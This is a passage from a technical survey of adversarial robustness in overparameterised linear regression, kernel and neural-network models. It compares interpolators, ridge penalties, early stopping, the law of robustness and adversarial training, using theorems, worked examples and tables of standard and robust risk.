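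If the variance of every weak direction falls tenfold, to 0.00001, the fitted noise still adds only 0.00025 to the standard risk, because the number of weak directions is the same. But W is now 10, and the squared length of the fitted noise rises to 25, because the weak features are √10 times smaller and their weights must be √10 times larger to reproduce the same noise.

These two changes cancel on a fresh input but not under attack, because the attack radius does not shrink with the features. Ordinary inputs have a standard deviation of about 0.003 along the direction of the fitted noise. An attack of radius 0.2 can move an input 63 standard deviations in that direction, which changes the output by 0.2 × 5 = 1, or one standard deviation of the true output.

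A ridge penalty of λ = 0.1 makes the model fit much less of the noise. The factor 1/W in the memorising vector becomes 1/(W + nλ), which lowers it from 1/10 to 1/110. This makes the vector 11 times shorter and reduces its squared length from 25 to about 0.2. But the total penalty on the strong weights rises from 0.01 to 0.11, so the model recovers 90 per cent of each strong weight instead of 99 per cent, and the squared bias rises from about 0.0001 to 0.01.

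For Gaussian inputs and ε = 0.2, the large-sample approximations give the following values. Both risks again exclude the noise in the test label.

| Model | Squared length of fitted noise | Total squared length | Standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True vector θ\* | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Interpolator, W = 100 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 0.011 | 0.21 |
| Interpolator, W = 10 | 25 | 26 | 0.003 | 1.1 |
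| Ridge with λ = 0.1, W = 10 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.012 | 0.09 |
| Always predicting zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The interpolator with W = 10 has the lowest standard risk of the three trained models, but under attack it does worse than always predicting zero. The ridge penalty raises the squared error on new noisy labels from 0.253 to 0.262, about 4 per cent, but cuts the robust risk by more than 90 per cent. The exact strength of the penalty is not critical, since values of 0.05 and 0.2 give robust risks of about 0.10 and 0.11.

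The gap between the two interpolators depends partly on whether the attack radius scales with input length. Cutting the weak variances reduces the typical input length from 10.5 to 4.5, so a fixed radius of 0.2 is a larger share of the shorter input. If the radius scaled with input length, the attack radius for the interpolator with W = 100 would be 0.47, and its robust risk would be 0.90.

### A trade-off theorem for ridge regression

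Hao and Zhang also ask whether some ridge penalty can keep both risks low. Let $\hat\theta_\lambda$ be the ridge estimate and $\hat\theta_0$ the minimum-norm interpolator. Under extra conditions, they prove that for every choice of λ,

$$\frac{R(\hat\theta_\lambda)}{\|\theta^*\|_2^2\,R(\hat\theta_0)}+\frac{R_\epsilon(\hat\theta_\lambda)}{\epsilon^2}\to\infty\qquad\text{as }n\to\infty .$$

If the robust risk stays bounded and the length of θ\* is fixed, the ratio of the standard risk to the interpolator's must therefore tend to infinity. The standard risk can still tend to zero, but more slowly than the interpolator's. For example, a penalty of λ = √(W/n) keeps the squared length of the fitted noise below σ² for every n. In benign problems this λ tends to zero, so the bias does too if the signal lies in a fixed set of strong directions.

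The extra conditions require the variances and the signal to fall off slowly from one direction to the next, and the noise not to drown the signal. Hao and Zhang express the main condition through a quantity they call the cross effective rank:

$$s_k=\frac{\sum_{j>k}v_j(\theta^*_j)^2}{\|\theta^*\|_2^2}\cdot\frac{\sum_{j>k}v_j}{v_{k+1}^2},$$

where $v_j$ is the variance along direction j and $\theta^*_j$ is the true weight there. For some k below k\*, the number of strong directions, $s_k$ must reach $n\sqrt{\max(k^*/n,\ n/R_{k^*})}$, where $R_{k^*}$ is the effective rank of the weak directions.

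One qualifying example has variances $j^{-(1+1/\sqrt n)}$, which decay barely faster than $1/j$, and noise variance $n^{-1/4}$. Its weak directions have a total variance of about $\sqrt n$, so the squared length of the fitted noise grows like $n^{1/4}$, which is 10 for $n = 10{,}000$.

The worked example with W = 10 is consistent with the theorem. The ridge penalty quadrupled the standard risk, but from a very small value. The theorem concerns the limit of a growing ratio and sets no minimum for the increase at n = 1,000. The variances in the example also drop too abruptly to meet the main condition. The largest value of $s_k$ for k below 10 is 20, which is below the threshold of 1,000 × √0.01 = 100. With W = 100 the largest value is 110, which just passes, though a condition about limits means little at a single sample size.

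Hao and Zhang acknowledge that the trade-off can disappear when the variances or the true weights fall quickly, because one can then discard all but the leading directions. In the example, ordinary least squares on the ten strong features has a standard risk of 0.0025 and a robust risk of about 0.06, both lower than ridge's. However, they point out that in practice people rarely know enough about the variances to choose how many directions to keep.

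### Can any interpolator escape?

The minimum-norm interpolator is one of many perfect fits, and a nonlinear model might fit the noise less harmfully. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, prove a lower bound that holds for every interpolator, whatever its form or number of parameters. They assume that the inputs are spread fairly evenly over a d-dimensional unit cube, with d fixed as n grows, and that the label noise is Gaussian. They also assume that the true function is bounded and has smoothness β, which for whole numbers is roughly the number of derivatives it has.

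If a method need not fit the data, the best worst-case robust risk it can guarantee is of order

$$\epsilon^{2\min(1,\beta)}+n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)} .$$

The first term arises because the true function varies within the attack radius, and the second is the usual error of learning a smooth function from n noisy examples. For interpolators, Peng and Yang prove that a third term is unavoidable. Write $e_i$ for the noise in label i, to keep it apart from the attack radius ε. The extra term is

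$$\int \mathbb E\max_{i:\ \|x_i-x\|\le\epsilon} e_i^2\,dx ,$$

the average, over positions x in the cube, of the largest squared noise value among the training examples within reach of x.

Suppose the true function is zero everywhere. An interpolator must then output the label noise $e_i$ at training input $x_i$. If $x_i$ lies within ε of the test input, the adversary can move the test input to $x_i$ and cause an error of $e_i$. If several training inputs are within reach, the adversary picks the one with the largest noise. This argument uses only the model's values at the training inputs, so it holds however the model behaves between them.

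Fitting noisy labels need not raise the standard risk. Peng and Yang take a good estimator that does not interpolate and change its value only at the n training inputs, so that it fits every label. A fresh input almost never coincides with a training input, so the standard risk does not change. But the robust risk rises to the order of the lower bound for interpolating estimators, so this bound is the best possible up to constants. A continuous function can do the same with a very narrow spike at each training input.

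### Why more data can make it worse

The number of training inputs within the adversary's reach is proportional to $n\epsilon^d$. When this number is much smaller than 1, the extra term is about as small, because the adversary usually has no training input to move to. Once the number reaches a constant, the robust risk of any interpolator stops converging to zero. When it exceeds a multiple of $\ln n$, the extra term grows like $\ln(n\epsilon^d)$, because the largest of many noise values increases with their number.

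Suppose there are 1,000 training inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, with noise variance σ² = 0.25 and an attack radius of 0.01. About 20 training inputs lie within reach of a typical test input. The largest of 20 squared Gaussian noise values averages about 4.9σ², so if the true function is zero, every interpolator has a robust risk of at least about 1.2. With 10,000 training inputs, about 200 lie within reach, and the bound rises to about 2.2. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. A method that averages nearby labels benefits from the extra data, because averaging more labels cancels more of the noise.

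The results also cover models that only have to come within a tolerance τ of each label. The noise then counts only to the extent that it exceeds τ. Peng and Yang show that the extra term is harmless when τ is at least a suitable multiple of √(ln n). The largest of n Gaussian noise values is about σ√(2 ln n), or 3.7σ for 1,000 examples, so a model with this tolerance hardly needs to fit any noise. If τ grows more slowly than √(ln n) and the attack radius is at least $n^{-1/d}$, the robust risk falls more slowly than any power of n.

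The radius $n^{-1/d}$ at which the robust risk stops converging rises quickly with dimension. For n = 1,000, it is 0.001 in one dimension and 0.5 in ten. Peng and Yang conclude that neural networks that nearly interpolate their data are fundamentally incapable of optimal robustness. For images, however, this bound covers only very large attacks unless the images occupy a region of much lower dimension. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 pixel values each, so on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 the critical radius, ignoring constants, is 0.996, which is nearly enough to turn any image into any other and far larger than a small attack.

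In high dimensions, then, fragility must come from how the model behaves between training inputs. In the linear example with W = 10, training inputs are typically about 6.3 apart, far beyond the reach of an attack of radius 0.2. But a linear model has the same slope everywhere, so large weights that fit the noise at one input also make the output steep everywhere else.

### Simulations and a car data set

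Peng and Yang tested six methods on artificial data with a single input between −2 and 2 and noise variance 0.5. The table gives median squared errors over 100 repetitions, with 80 training examples and x³ − x as the true function. The test compares predictions with the true function, so the errors exclude label noise.

| Method | Error without attack | Error with ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial regression | 0.072 | 0.158 |
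| Same, moved to within 0.91 of each training label | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Same, moved to within 0.3 of each training label | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomials with weights that force an exact fit | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Minimum-norm two-layer neural network | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The methods in the first three rows differ only at the training inputs, so comparing them isolates the effect of fitting noise. Their errors without an attack are identical, but the method that fits the training data most closely has three times the robust error of ordinary local polynomial regression. The network's figures are less reliable, since its median under attack has a standard error of 2.155.

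Peng and Yang also tested another true function, x + cos(3x), with an attack radius of 0.1. When they increased the training set from 80 to 300 examples, the robust error of local polynomial regression fell from 0.191 to 0.121, but with the weights that force an exact fit, it rose from 1.233 to 2.246, as the theory predicts.

They also trained a network with three hidden layers to predict cars' fuel consumption from their weight and horsepower, with each input scaled to run from 0 to 1. They randomly split the 392 cars in the Auto MPG data set into 300 for training and 92 for testing, and repeated this 100 times. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, the median squared error on unaltered test inputs rose 14 per cent, from 0.595 to 0.681. When an attack could change each input by up to 0.1, the median rose from 1.313 to 3.042. Error was lowest at epoch 20 under attack and at epoch 30 on unaltered inputs,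 so the best time to stop training was earlier under attack.

When the network used all the available predictors, both errors were lower and the robust error rose proportionally less. Peng and Yang attribute the smaller rise to the higher dimension. But the added predictors also help explain fuel consumption, leaving less unexplained variation to memorise. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

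### Stopping a wide network early

A wide enough neural network can fit its data while its weights barely move from their starting values. It then behaves like a linear model whose features are the derivatives of its initial output with respect to each weight. The neural tangent kernel of two inputs is the inner product of their features. If the initial output is zero, gradient descent on the square loss converges to the minimum-norm interpolator in this feature space.

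Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, compare this final interpolator with the model partway through training. Let μ be an eigenvalue of the kernel matrix of the training inputs, divided by n. By training time t, gradient descent has fitted a fraction $1-e^{-t\mu}$ of the labels' component along the corresponding eigenvector. Stopping at time t therefore acts much like a ridge penalty of strength 1/t, as in linear regression. Smooth patterns in the labels lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, so gradient descent fits them early. Noise is spread over all the eigenvectors, so much of it is fitted late.

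Suppose the true function has s square-integrable derivatives, with s above d/2. Hou and colleagues prove that stopping at time $n^{(d+1)/(2s+d)}$ gives a robust risk of order

$$n^{-2s/(2s+d)}+\epsilon^{2\min(1,s)} ,$$

and that no method can guarantee a better order over all such functions. The stopping time does not depend on the attack radius, and setting ε to zero gives the best order for standard risk. In this setting one stopping time is therefore good enough for both risks, up to constant factors. Constants can still matter in practice, as the different stopping times for the car data suggest. The formula also requires knowing how smooth the true function is.

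If training continues to the end and the number of training inputs within the adversary's reach tends to infinity, the robust risk grows at least as fast as $\ln(n\epsilon^d)$. Hou and colleagues prove that this growth begins by time $n^{1+6/d}$. In one dimension with 1,000 examples, that time is $10^{21}$, while the recommended stopping time for s = 1 is about 100, ignoring constants, so the theorem is a poor guide to when the damage begins.

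In simulations, the damage appears far sooner. The simulations followed the exact kernel dynamics on one- and five-dimensional artificial data, and on a medical data set for predicting diabetes progression from ten measurements. In each case the robust risk fell and then rose. The rise was steep in one dimension, while on the other two data sets the risk levelled off above its minimum. The robust risk also fell and then rose for a network with 100,000 hidden units trained on ten examples. The network's output was smooth at the best stopping time, but by the end of training it had sharp peaks at the noisy training points.

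These peaks can be benign for standard risk. In 2023 Haas and colleagues modified the neural tangent kernel by adding a second kernel that is almost zero unless two inputs nearly coincide. The second kernel acts as a built-in ridge penalty and absorbs the noise, as weak features do in a linear model. It does this with a narrow spike at each training input. The standard risk of this interpolator tends to zero, but Hou and colleagues prove that its robust risk diverges after enough training.

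One attempt to repair the fully trained model was to average its predictions over randomly perturbed copies of each input, discarding the extremes. This kept the robust risk stable on the one-dimensional data but performed poorly on the five-dimensional and medical data.

Hao and Zhang proved that the robust risk of wide two-layer networks diverges under benign overfitting. Hou and colleagues object that the proof's assumptions effectively reduce the network to a linear model of the inputs. Their analysis allows deeper networks and more general true functions, but it keeps the input dimension fixed and still assumes that the weights barely move during training. Neither result covers networks that learn new features.

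### The law of robustness

Another line of theory seems to favour overparameterisation. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in a function's output per unit change in its input. For a linear model this is the Euclidean length of θ. They consider any family of functions with p adjustable parameters, n training examples and inputs of dimension d whose typical length is about 1. If a function in the family has a training error below the noise level by a fixed amount, then, up to constants and logarithms,

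$$\text{Lipschitz constant}\ \gtrsim\ \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

Fitting n labels normally takes only about n parameters, but fitting them with a function that has a bounded Lipschitz constant takes about nd, where d is the number of features per example. A thousand examples with a hundred features each would need about 100,000 parameters.

The theorem assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a property of high-dimensional Gaussians and spheres that makes any function with a small Lipschitz constant nearly constant over most inputs. If labels of ±1 are chosen at random, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L can be close to at most one of the two values on a typical input, because it is nearly constant. The chance that it fits the other value is at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$, so the chance that it fits all n labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$, again ignoring constants.

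If a family contains N functions, the probability that at least one of them fits is at most $Ne^{-nd/L^2}$, so a fit is likely only if $\ln N$ is at least of order $nd/L^2$. For this purpose, a family with p parameters behaves like a finite collection with $\ln N$ close to p, provided the parameters are not enormous and small changes in them change the function only slightly. Substituting p for $\ln N$ and rearranging gives the law that L must be at least of order $\sqrt{nd/p}$ for a fit to be likely.

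Bubeck and Sellke also show that about nd parameters are enough for a smooth fit. Random inputs on a high-dimensional unit sphere are almost always more than 1 apart, so one can fit the data by placing a smooth bump of radius 1 at each training input, with a height equal to its label. Storing the n inputs and labels takes n(d + 1) numbers.

Bubeck and Sellke compare their law of robustness with the robust networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on MNIST, though they call the comparison highly speculative. If the 60,000 digits have an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law requires between one and ten million parameters. The networks' accuracy under attack rose sharply at about 200,000 parameters and reached roughly 95 per cent at about three million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning suggests 10 to 100 billion parameters, well above the 0.1 to 1 billion in the robustly trained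 networks of the time. Both estimates depend heavily on the guessed dimension, and the law concerns the largest slope of a function rather than its accuracy under attack.

According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), later work has extended the law to input distributions without isoperimetry and to common classification losses.

### Why enough parameters are not enough

The law sets a minimum number of parameters for a smooth fit, but a model above the minimum may still be fragile. A smooth fit may also predict badly, as the bump function does. On a high-dimensional sphere, a fresh input is about 1.4 away from every training input, which puts it outside all the bumps, so the function outputs zero. This output is stable under small attacks but carries no information about the label.

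Adding bumps to a good predictor would work better. If each bump corrects only the predictor's error on one training label, the result fits all the labels, and a small attack on a fresh input does not reach any bump. A robust interpolator can therefore exist in high dimensions. This does not conflict with Peng and Yang's lower bound, because the adversary has no training input within reach. But one would have to find the good predictor first, and ordinary training does not make this kind of correction.

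A linear model cannot meet the law's minimum, because it has exactly as many parameters as input features. With p = d, the law gives a Lipschitz constant of order √n, however many features there are. The formula for fitted noise gives the same order when the inputs have length about 1 and many weak features of equal variance, since W is then close to 1 and the fitted noise has length σ√n. Hao and Zhang present their result as disproving the conjecture, suggested by the law, that overparameterisation with benign overfitting improves robustness, but for linear models the law itself already rules out a smooth fit to the noise.

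Nonlinear models with equally many parameters can also differ in robustness. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, study two kinds of network trained to a minimum-norm fit. They measure sensitivity at a test input as the length of the input times the length of the output's gradient there. A robust model's sensitivity stays bounded as the data set and the input dimension grow.

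In the random-features model, the first layer's weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the second layer. For a broad class of activation functions (the nonlinear functions applied at each hidden unit), Bombari and colleagues prove that sensitivity grows at least like $n^{1/6}$, no matter how many hidden units the network has. The proof requires $n$ to be well below $d^{3/2}$. The guaranteed growth is slow. Ignoring constants, the lower bound is only 10 for a million examples.

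The other model is the neural tangent kernel of a two-layer network with an even activation, which gives the same output for a number and its negative. Its sensitivity is of order √(nd/p), which matches the law, so the model becomes robust once p is large enough. The activation matters because the result for random features requires the activation's average slope over Gaussian inputs to be non-zero, and an even function's average slope is zero. In experiments with random features on artificial data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, sensitivity was much higher with the non-even tanh activation than with the even square function.

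The law also does not rule out robust models with fewer parameters, because it applies only to functions whose training error is below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke point out that early stopping could avoid the law's conclusion by ending training once the error reaches the noise level.

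## Why a penalty helps against attack even without noise: linear regression

A ridge penalty can lower the robust risk even when the labels are exact. Donhauser and colleagues derive a formula for this risk when the features are independent Gaussians with variance 1. The formula implies that some positive penalty helps whenever d exceeds n. With fewer examples than features, even an interpolator fitted to noiseless labels recovers only part of the true vector and puts spurious weights on other directions. The adversary can exploit those weights, and a penalty shrinks them. The gain is small at moderate d/n, and at large d/n it comes mainly from pushing every prediction towards zero.

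### The robust risk of a ridge estimate

Let θ\* have length 1 and let every label be exactly $\langle\theta^*,x\rangle$. The adversary may add any perturbation δ of Euclidean length up to ε that is orthogonal to θ\*, so the true answer stays the same. Split the estimate into a useful part and a spurious part:

$$\hat\theta=c\,\theta^*+w,\qquad w\perp\theta^* .$$

The perturbation changes the model's output only through w, by at most $\epsilon\|w\|_2$. Write P for $\|w\|_2^2$. The standard risk is $R=\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_2^2=(1-c)^2+P$.

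On an unaltered input, the error is a Gaussian variable with variance R, which we can write as √R z with z standard Gaussian. The adversary pushes the output further in the direction of the existing error, so the worst squared error is $(\sqrt R\,|z|+\epsilon\sqrt P)^2$. The average of z² is 1 and the average of |z| is √(2/π), so

$$R_\epsilon=R+\epsilon^2P+\sqrt{\frac{8\epsilon^2PR}{\pi}} .$$

For ridge regression, R and P have simple limits as n and d grow at a fixed ratio g = d/n. The earlier ridge formula gives $R=\lambda^2m'(-\lambda)$ when there is no noise, where m(−λ) is the average of 1/(s + λ) over the eigenvalues s of the data. The estimate misses a share λ/(s + λ) of the true weight along each eigenvector, so on average it misses 1 − c = λm(−λ). Therefore

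$$P=R-\lambda^2m(-\lambda)^2 .$$

Label noise would add its full variance term to both R and P, because in high dimensions almost all of the fitted noise is orthogonal to any fixed direction. In simulations with 1,000 training examples, Donhauser and colleagues found risks close to these limits. The robust risk also bounds the standard risk after a shift in the average test input, provided the shift is orthogonal to θ\* and no longer than ε.

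As before, the noiseless interpolator is the projection of θ\* onto the span of the training inputs, with squared length 1/g and standard risk R = 1 − 1/g. The inner product of a projection with the original vector equals the projection's squared length, so c is also 1/g, and P = 1/g − 1/g².

At g = 2, the interpolator recovers half of the true vector and has a spurious part of length 0.5. With ε = 0.4, the robust risk is 0.5 + 0.04 + 0.226 = 0.766. At g = 8, it recovers an eighth of the true vector and has a spurious part of length 0.33. The robust risk is then 0.875 + 0.018 + 0.197 = 1.090, which is worse than always predicting zero.

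### Why a small penalty always helps

The interpolator is the closest point to θ\* within the span of the training inputs, so its error, $\hat\theta-\theta^*$, is orthogonal to that span. A small penalty shrinks the estimate but keeps it inside the span, so the estimate moves at right angles to the error. By Pythagoras' theorem, the standard risk rises only by the square of the distance the estimate moves. If the penalty moves the estimate by 0.01, the standard risk increases by 0.0001.

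The spurious part, by contrast, shrinks by an amount proportional to the penalty when the penalty is small. For small λ, P falls by about 2λ/g², while the squared error in the useful part, (1 − c)², rises by the same amount. These changes cancel in the standard risk but not in the robust risk, where the spurious part has more weight because the adversary attacks only through it. For every attack radius above zero and every g above 1, a sufficiently small positive penalty therefore lowers the robust risk. When d is smaller than n, the interpolator is θ\* and has no spurious part to shrink.

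Donhauser and colleagues describe the mechanism slightly differently. They observe that the length of the spurious part falls faster than the error in the useful part grows when d/n is large. For small penalties this holds only when g exceeds 2. At g = 2 the two lengths change at the same rate, but a penalty still helps because the adversary gives the spurious part more weight.

With g = 2 and ε = 0.4, the best penalty is about 0.2. It reduces P from 0.250 to 0.188 but raises the squared error in the useful part from 0.250 to 0.330, so the standard risk rises from 0.500 to 0.517. The error added by the attack falls by more, from 0.266 to 0.229, so the robust risk falls to 0.746.

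Donhauser and colleagues see similar benefits from early stopping in their noiseless simulations but leave a proof to future work. In this linear model, the geometric argument applies to early stopping too, because gradient descent started from zero also stays in the span of the training inputs, and stopping it shortly before convergence leaves the estimate slightly shrunken within that span.

### How much the penalty gains

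The formula gives these values for ε = 0.4. Both ridge columns use the penalty that minimises robust risk.

| d/n | Interpolator: standard risk | Robust risk | Best λ | Ridge: standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.333 | 0.543 | 0.03 | 0.338 | 0.537 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.766 | 0.2 | 0.517 | 0.746 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 1.019 | 3.5 | 0.817 | 0.955 |
| 8 | 0.875 | 1.090 | 60 | 0.973 | 0.999 |

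At g = 2, the penalty cuts the robust risk by less than 3 per cent. The cut grows to 8 per cent at g = 8, but the penalised model, with λ = 60, then keeps only about 1.5 per cent of the true weight and hardly differs from one that always predicts zero. The gap that Donhauser and colleagues report at high d/n is real, but it mostly reflects how bad the interpolator has become.

At still larger ratios, ridge cannot improve on predicting zero. A very short weight vector beats predicting zero only if its useful component $c$ exceeds $\epsilon\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times the length of its spurious part. For any ridge estimate, $c$ is at most $1/\sqrt{g-1}$ times that length. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, predicting zero is therefore better than every ridge estimate once $g$ exceeds about 10.8.

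Ridge also does worse here than shrinking all the weights equally. The best ridge has a robust risk of 0.746, while multiplying every weight of the g = 2 interpolator by 0.75 gives 0.728. Ridge shrinks most in the directions where the training inputs vary least. When labels are noisy, the fit is least reliable in those directions. With exact labels, the fit is equally accurate throughout the span, so the uneven shrinkage only distorts it.

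Noise makes the penalty much more useful. With noise variance 0.2, again at g = 2 and ε = 0.4, the interpolator's robust risk is 1.130. A penalty of about 1.3 lowers it by 24 per cent, to 0.861. The best penalty for standard risk in the same problem is 0.4, so tuning λ on unaltered inputs would give a value too small to minimise robust risk.

### Two meanings of "robust"

Hao and Zhang remark that a model which interpolates noiseless data is always robust. This is consistent with the table, because by "robust" they mean that the effect of an attack stays bounded, which it does because the interpolator's norm cannot exceed that of θ\*. At g = 8, an attack of radius 0.4 can change the interpolator's output by at most 0.14. Its robust risk is 1.090 mostly because it was already inaccurate before the attack.

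The kind of divergence that Hao and Zhang study also cannot occur in the setting of Donhauser and colleagues. The spurious part w is one component of the total error $\hat\theta-\theta^*$, so P cannot exceed R, and the robust risk is at most (1 + ε)²R. With ε = 0.4, an attack can at most roughly double the error, with or without label noise. Divergence requires weak directions, and there are none when all features have equal variance. Hao and Zhang accordingly call the adversarial effect in this setting mild.

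### Does adversarial training interpolate?

Adversarial training might seem to make a separate penalty unnecessary. For regression under a Euclidean attack, its loss is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|r_i|+\epsilon\|\theta\|_2\big)^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nr_i^2+\epsilon^2\|\theta\|_2^2+\frac{2\epsilon\|\theta\|_2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n|r_i| ,$$

where $r_i=y_i-\langle\theta,x_i\rangle$ is the error on the unaltered example. The first two terms are ridge regression with λ = ε². Donhauser and colleagues conclude that adversarial training prevents interpolation and acts much like a ridge penalty. They therefore study estimators trained on unaltered inputs. The alternative of training only against perturbations orthogonal to θ\* would require knowing the direction of θ\* in advance.

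*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves a seemingly opposite result: when d exceeds n and the inputs are linearly independent, adversarial training returns exactly the minimum-norm interpolator for every perturbation radius up to a positive threshold, but not for any larger radius.

The two papers define interpolation differently. Donhauser and colleagues mean an adversarial training loss of zero. No model achieves this unless all labels are zero, because a non-zero θ leaves the term $\epsilon^2\|\theta\|_2^2$ in the loss and θ = 0 does not fit the non-zero labels. Ribeiro and colleagues use the term in its usual sense, an exact fit to the unaltered examples. In that sense, adversarial training interpolates at small radii, and the comparison with ridge fails there.

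The difference comes from the third term in the loss. For a single example with an input x of length 1 and label 1, setting θ = tx makes the square root of the adversarial loss |1 − t| + ε|t|. Between t = 0 and t = 1 its slope is ε − 1, so for any ε below 1 the minimum is at t = 1, a perfect fit. Once ε exceeds 1, the minimum jumps to t = 0. Ridge regression gives t = 1/(1 + λ), which gradually approaches a perfect fit as λ shrinks but doesn't reach it for any positive λ.

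With many examples, write the minimum-norm interpolator as $\hat\theta=\sum_ia_ix_i$. Moving away from it creates errors $r_i$, which raise the loss in proportion to the average of $|r_i|$. The same move can shorten the vector, but by at most $\sum_i|a_i||r_i|/\|\hat\theta\|_2$. Comparing the two effects example by example gives the threshold

$$\bar\epsilon=\frac{\|\hat\theta\|_2}{n\max_i|a_i|} .$$

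In a simulation with 60 examples and 200 features, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the training error dropped abruptly to zero at this radius, whereas ridge regression's training error declined smoothly as λ shrank. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) had already reported the threshold from experiments, and its bounds guarantee interpolation only at sufficiently small radii.

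For Gaussian features and exact labels, the coefficients $a_i$ behave like independent Gaussian values. The largest of 1,000 such values is typically about 3.4 standard deviations from zero, which puts the threshold near √(g − 1)/3.4, or about 0.3 at g = 2 and 0.8 at g = 8. Adversarial training with a radius of 0.4, the same as the test attack, therefore has some regularising effect at g = 2. At g = 8 it has no benefit because it returns the plain interpolator, whose robust risk of 1.090 is worse than that of predicting zero.

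A larger training radius would help. Ribeiro and colleagues show that adversarial training returns the zero vector once the radius reaches $\|\sum_iy_ix_i\|_2/\sum_i|y_i|$, which is about 3.8 for this data at g = 8. Since the best ridge estimate for a test attack of 0.4 is close to zero, a suitable training radius must be well above 0.4. In their experiments, the best training radius did not always equal the test radius either.

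### What a growing threshold means

Ribeiro and colleagues find that the threshold usually rises with d/n, and they take this as a sign that larger minimum-norm interpolators are more robust. Their supporting bound says that an attack of radius ε raises the square root of the expected squared error by at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\bar\epsilon}\times\sqrt{\text{adversarial training loss at radius }\bar\epsilon} .$$

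Because the interpolator has no errors on the unaltered examples, the square root equals $\bar\epsilon\|\hat\theta\|_2$. The threshold cancels, and the bound is $\epsilon\|\hat\theta\|_2$. This bound limits the extra error caused by an attack, as Hao and Zhang's argument does, but not the total error. In the noiseless example, the interpolator's norm falls between g = 2 and g = 8 while its robust risk rises from 0.766 to 1.090.

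*On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2020) studies the extreme case, where d/n tends to infinity. It proves that the Euclidean adversarial training loss then tends to zero, while the robust risk tends to that of a model that always predicts zero. The threshold helps to explain this result because it grows like √(g − 1). Any fixed radius eventually falls below it, and adversarial training then returns an interpolator whose length tends to zero. The paper also shows that adding a penalty on the sum of absolute weights solves the problem when only a few features matter.

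If n grows while d/n stays fixed, the threshold falls instead, because the largest of n Gaussian values keeps increasing. This fits with Peng and Yang's observation that the estimator does not interpolate in a 2020 analysis of adversarial training in linear regression by Javanmard and colleagues, which takes n and d to infinity together. Peng and Yang also report the analysis's main finding, that the lowest robust risk moves out of the overparameterised range as attacks become stronger. However, the threshold falls only like 1/√(ln n). At g = 8 it would still be about 0.5 with a million examples, so in practice a radius of 0.4 would still lead to interpolation.

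### Early stopping with unlimited data

Early stopping can improve robustness for a reason unrelated to overparameterisation. *Robust Linear Regression* (Scetbon and Dohmatob, 2023) assumes unlimited training data, so gradient descent run to convergence finds θ\* exactly. The adversary may perturb the input in any direction, including along θ\*. Under this attack, a vector shorter than θ\* can do better than θ\*.

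Suppose all features have variance 1 and θ\* has length 1. Gradient descent started from zero then moves straight towards θ\*, passing through every vector cθ\* with c between 0 and 1. The robust risk at each point is

$$(1-c)^2+\epsilon^2c^2+2\epsilon\sqrt{2/\pi}\;c(1-c) .$$

For ε up to about 0.80, the minimum is at c = 1, so gradient descent should run to the end. For ε above about 1.25, the minimum is at c = 0. In between, the minimum is reached by stopping partway. At ε = 1, stopping halfway gives a robust risk of 0.90, compared with 1.00 for θ\*. At the radius of 0.4 in the earlier examples, early stopping doesn't help when data are unlimited, so the benefit that Donhauser and colleagues find at that radius comes entirely from having fewer examples than features.

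When the features have unequal variances, gradient descent learns the weights in high-variance directions first. Scetbon and Dohmatob prove that under a Euclidean attack, the best stopping time still gives a robust risk at most 1.69 times the lowest any linear model can achieve. Their proof combines the correspondence between early stopping and ridge regression with an earlier result that the best linear model under such an attack is a ridge estimate.

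The guarantee fails when the adversary can change some features much more easily than others. In one instance of an example by Scetbon and Dohmatob, two features have variance 1 and true weights 0.1 and 1, and the adversary can change the first feature by up to 10 but the second by only up to 0.1. A model that ignores the first feature has a robust risk of about 0.04. Gradient descent learns both weights at the same relative speed, so it can't learn the second without also learning the first, and its robust risk is at least 0.9 whenever it stops. Rescaling the features to match the attack gives each one its own learning speed, and the factor of 1.69 then holds again.

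## Adversarial training with the logistic loss in high dimensions

In classification, adversarial training can often fit every perturbed training example, and it then converges to the robust max-margin classifier. Under a per-coordinate attack, Donhauser and colleagues find that this classifier has a higher robust risk than one trained with a ridge penalty or stopped early, even when every training label is correct. The penalty also lowers the standard risk, which it could not do in noiseless regression. A classifier's errors depend only on the direction of θ, so the penalty must help by changing that direction rather than by shrinking the predictions towards zero.

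### The loss and two kinds of perturbation

Donhauser and colleagues draw inputs with d independent Gaussian features of variance 1 and label each input by the sign of its first feature. The true vector θ\* is therefore (1, 0, …, 0). They chose a truth with a single non-zero weight because training against a per-coordinate attack favours sparse weight vectors, so this truth suits the method. Training minimises

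$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\delta_i}\ \log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i\langle\theta,x_i+\delta_i\rangle}\big)+\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2 ,$$

where each perturbation $\delta_i$ may change every feature by up to ε. As λ falls to zero, the direction of the solution approaches the robust max-margin direction whenever the perturbed training set can be fitted perfectly.

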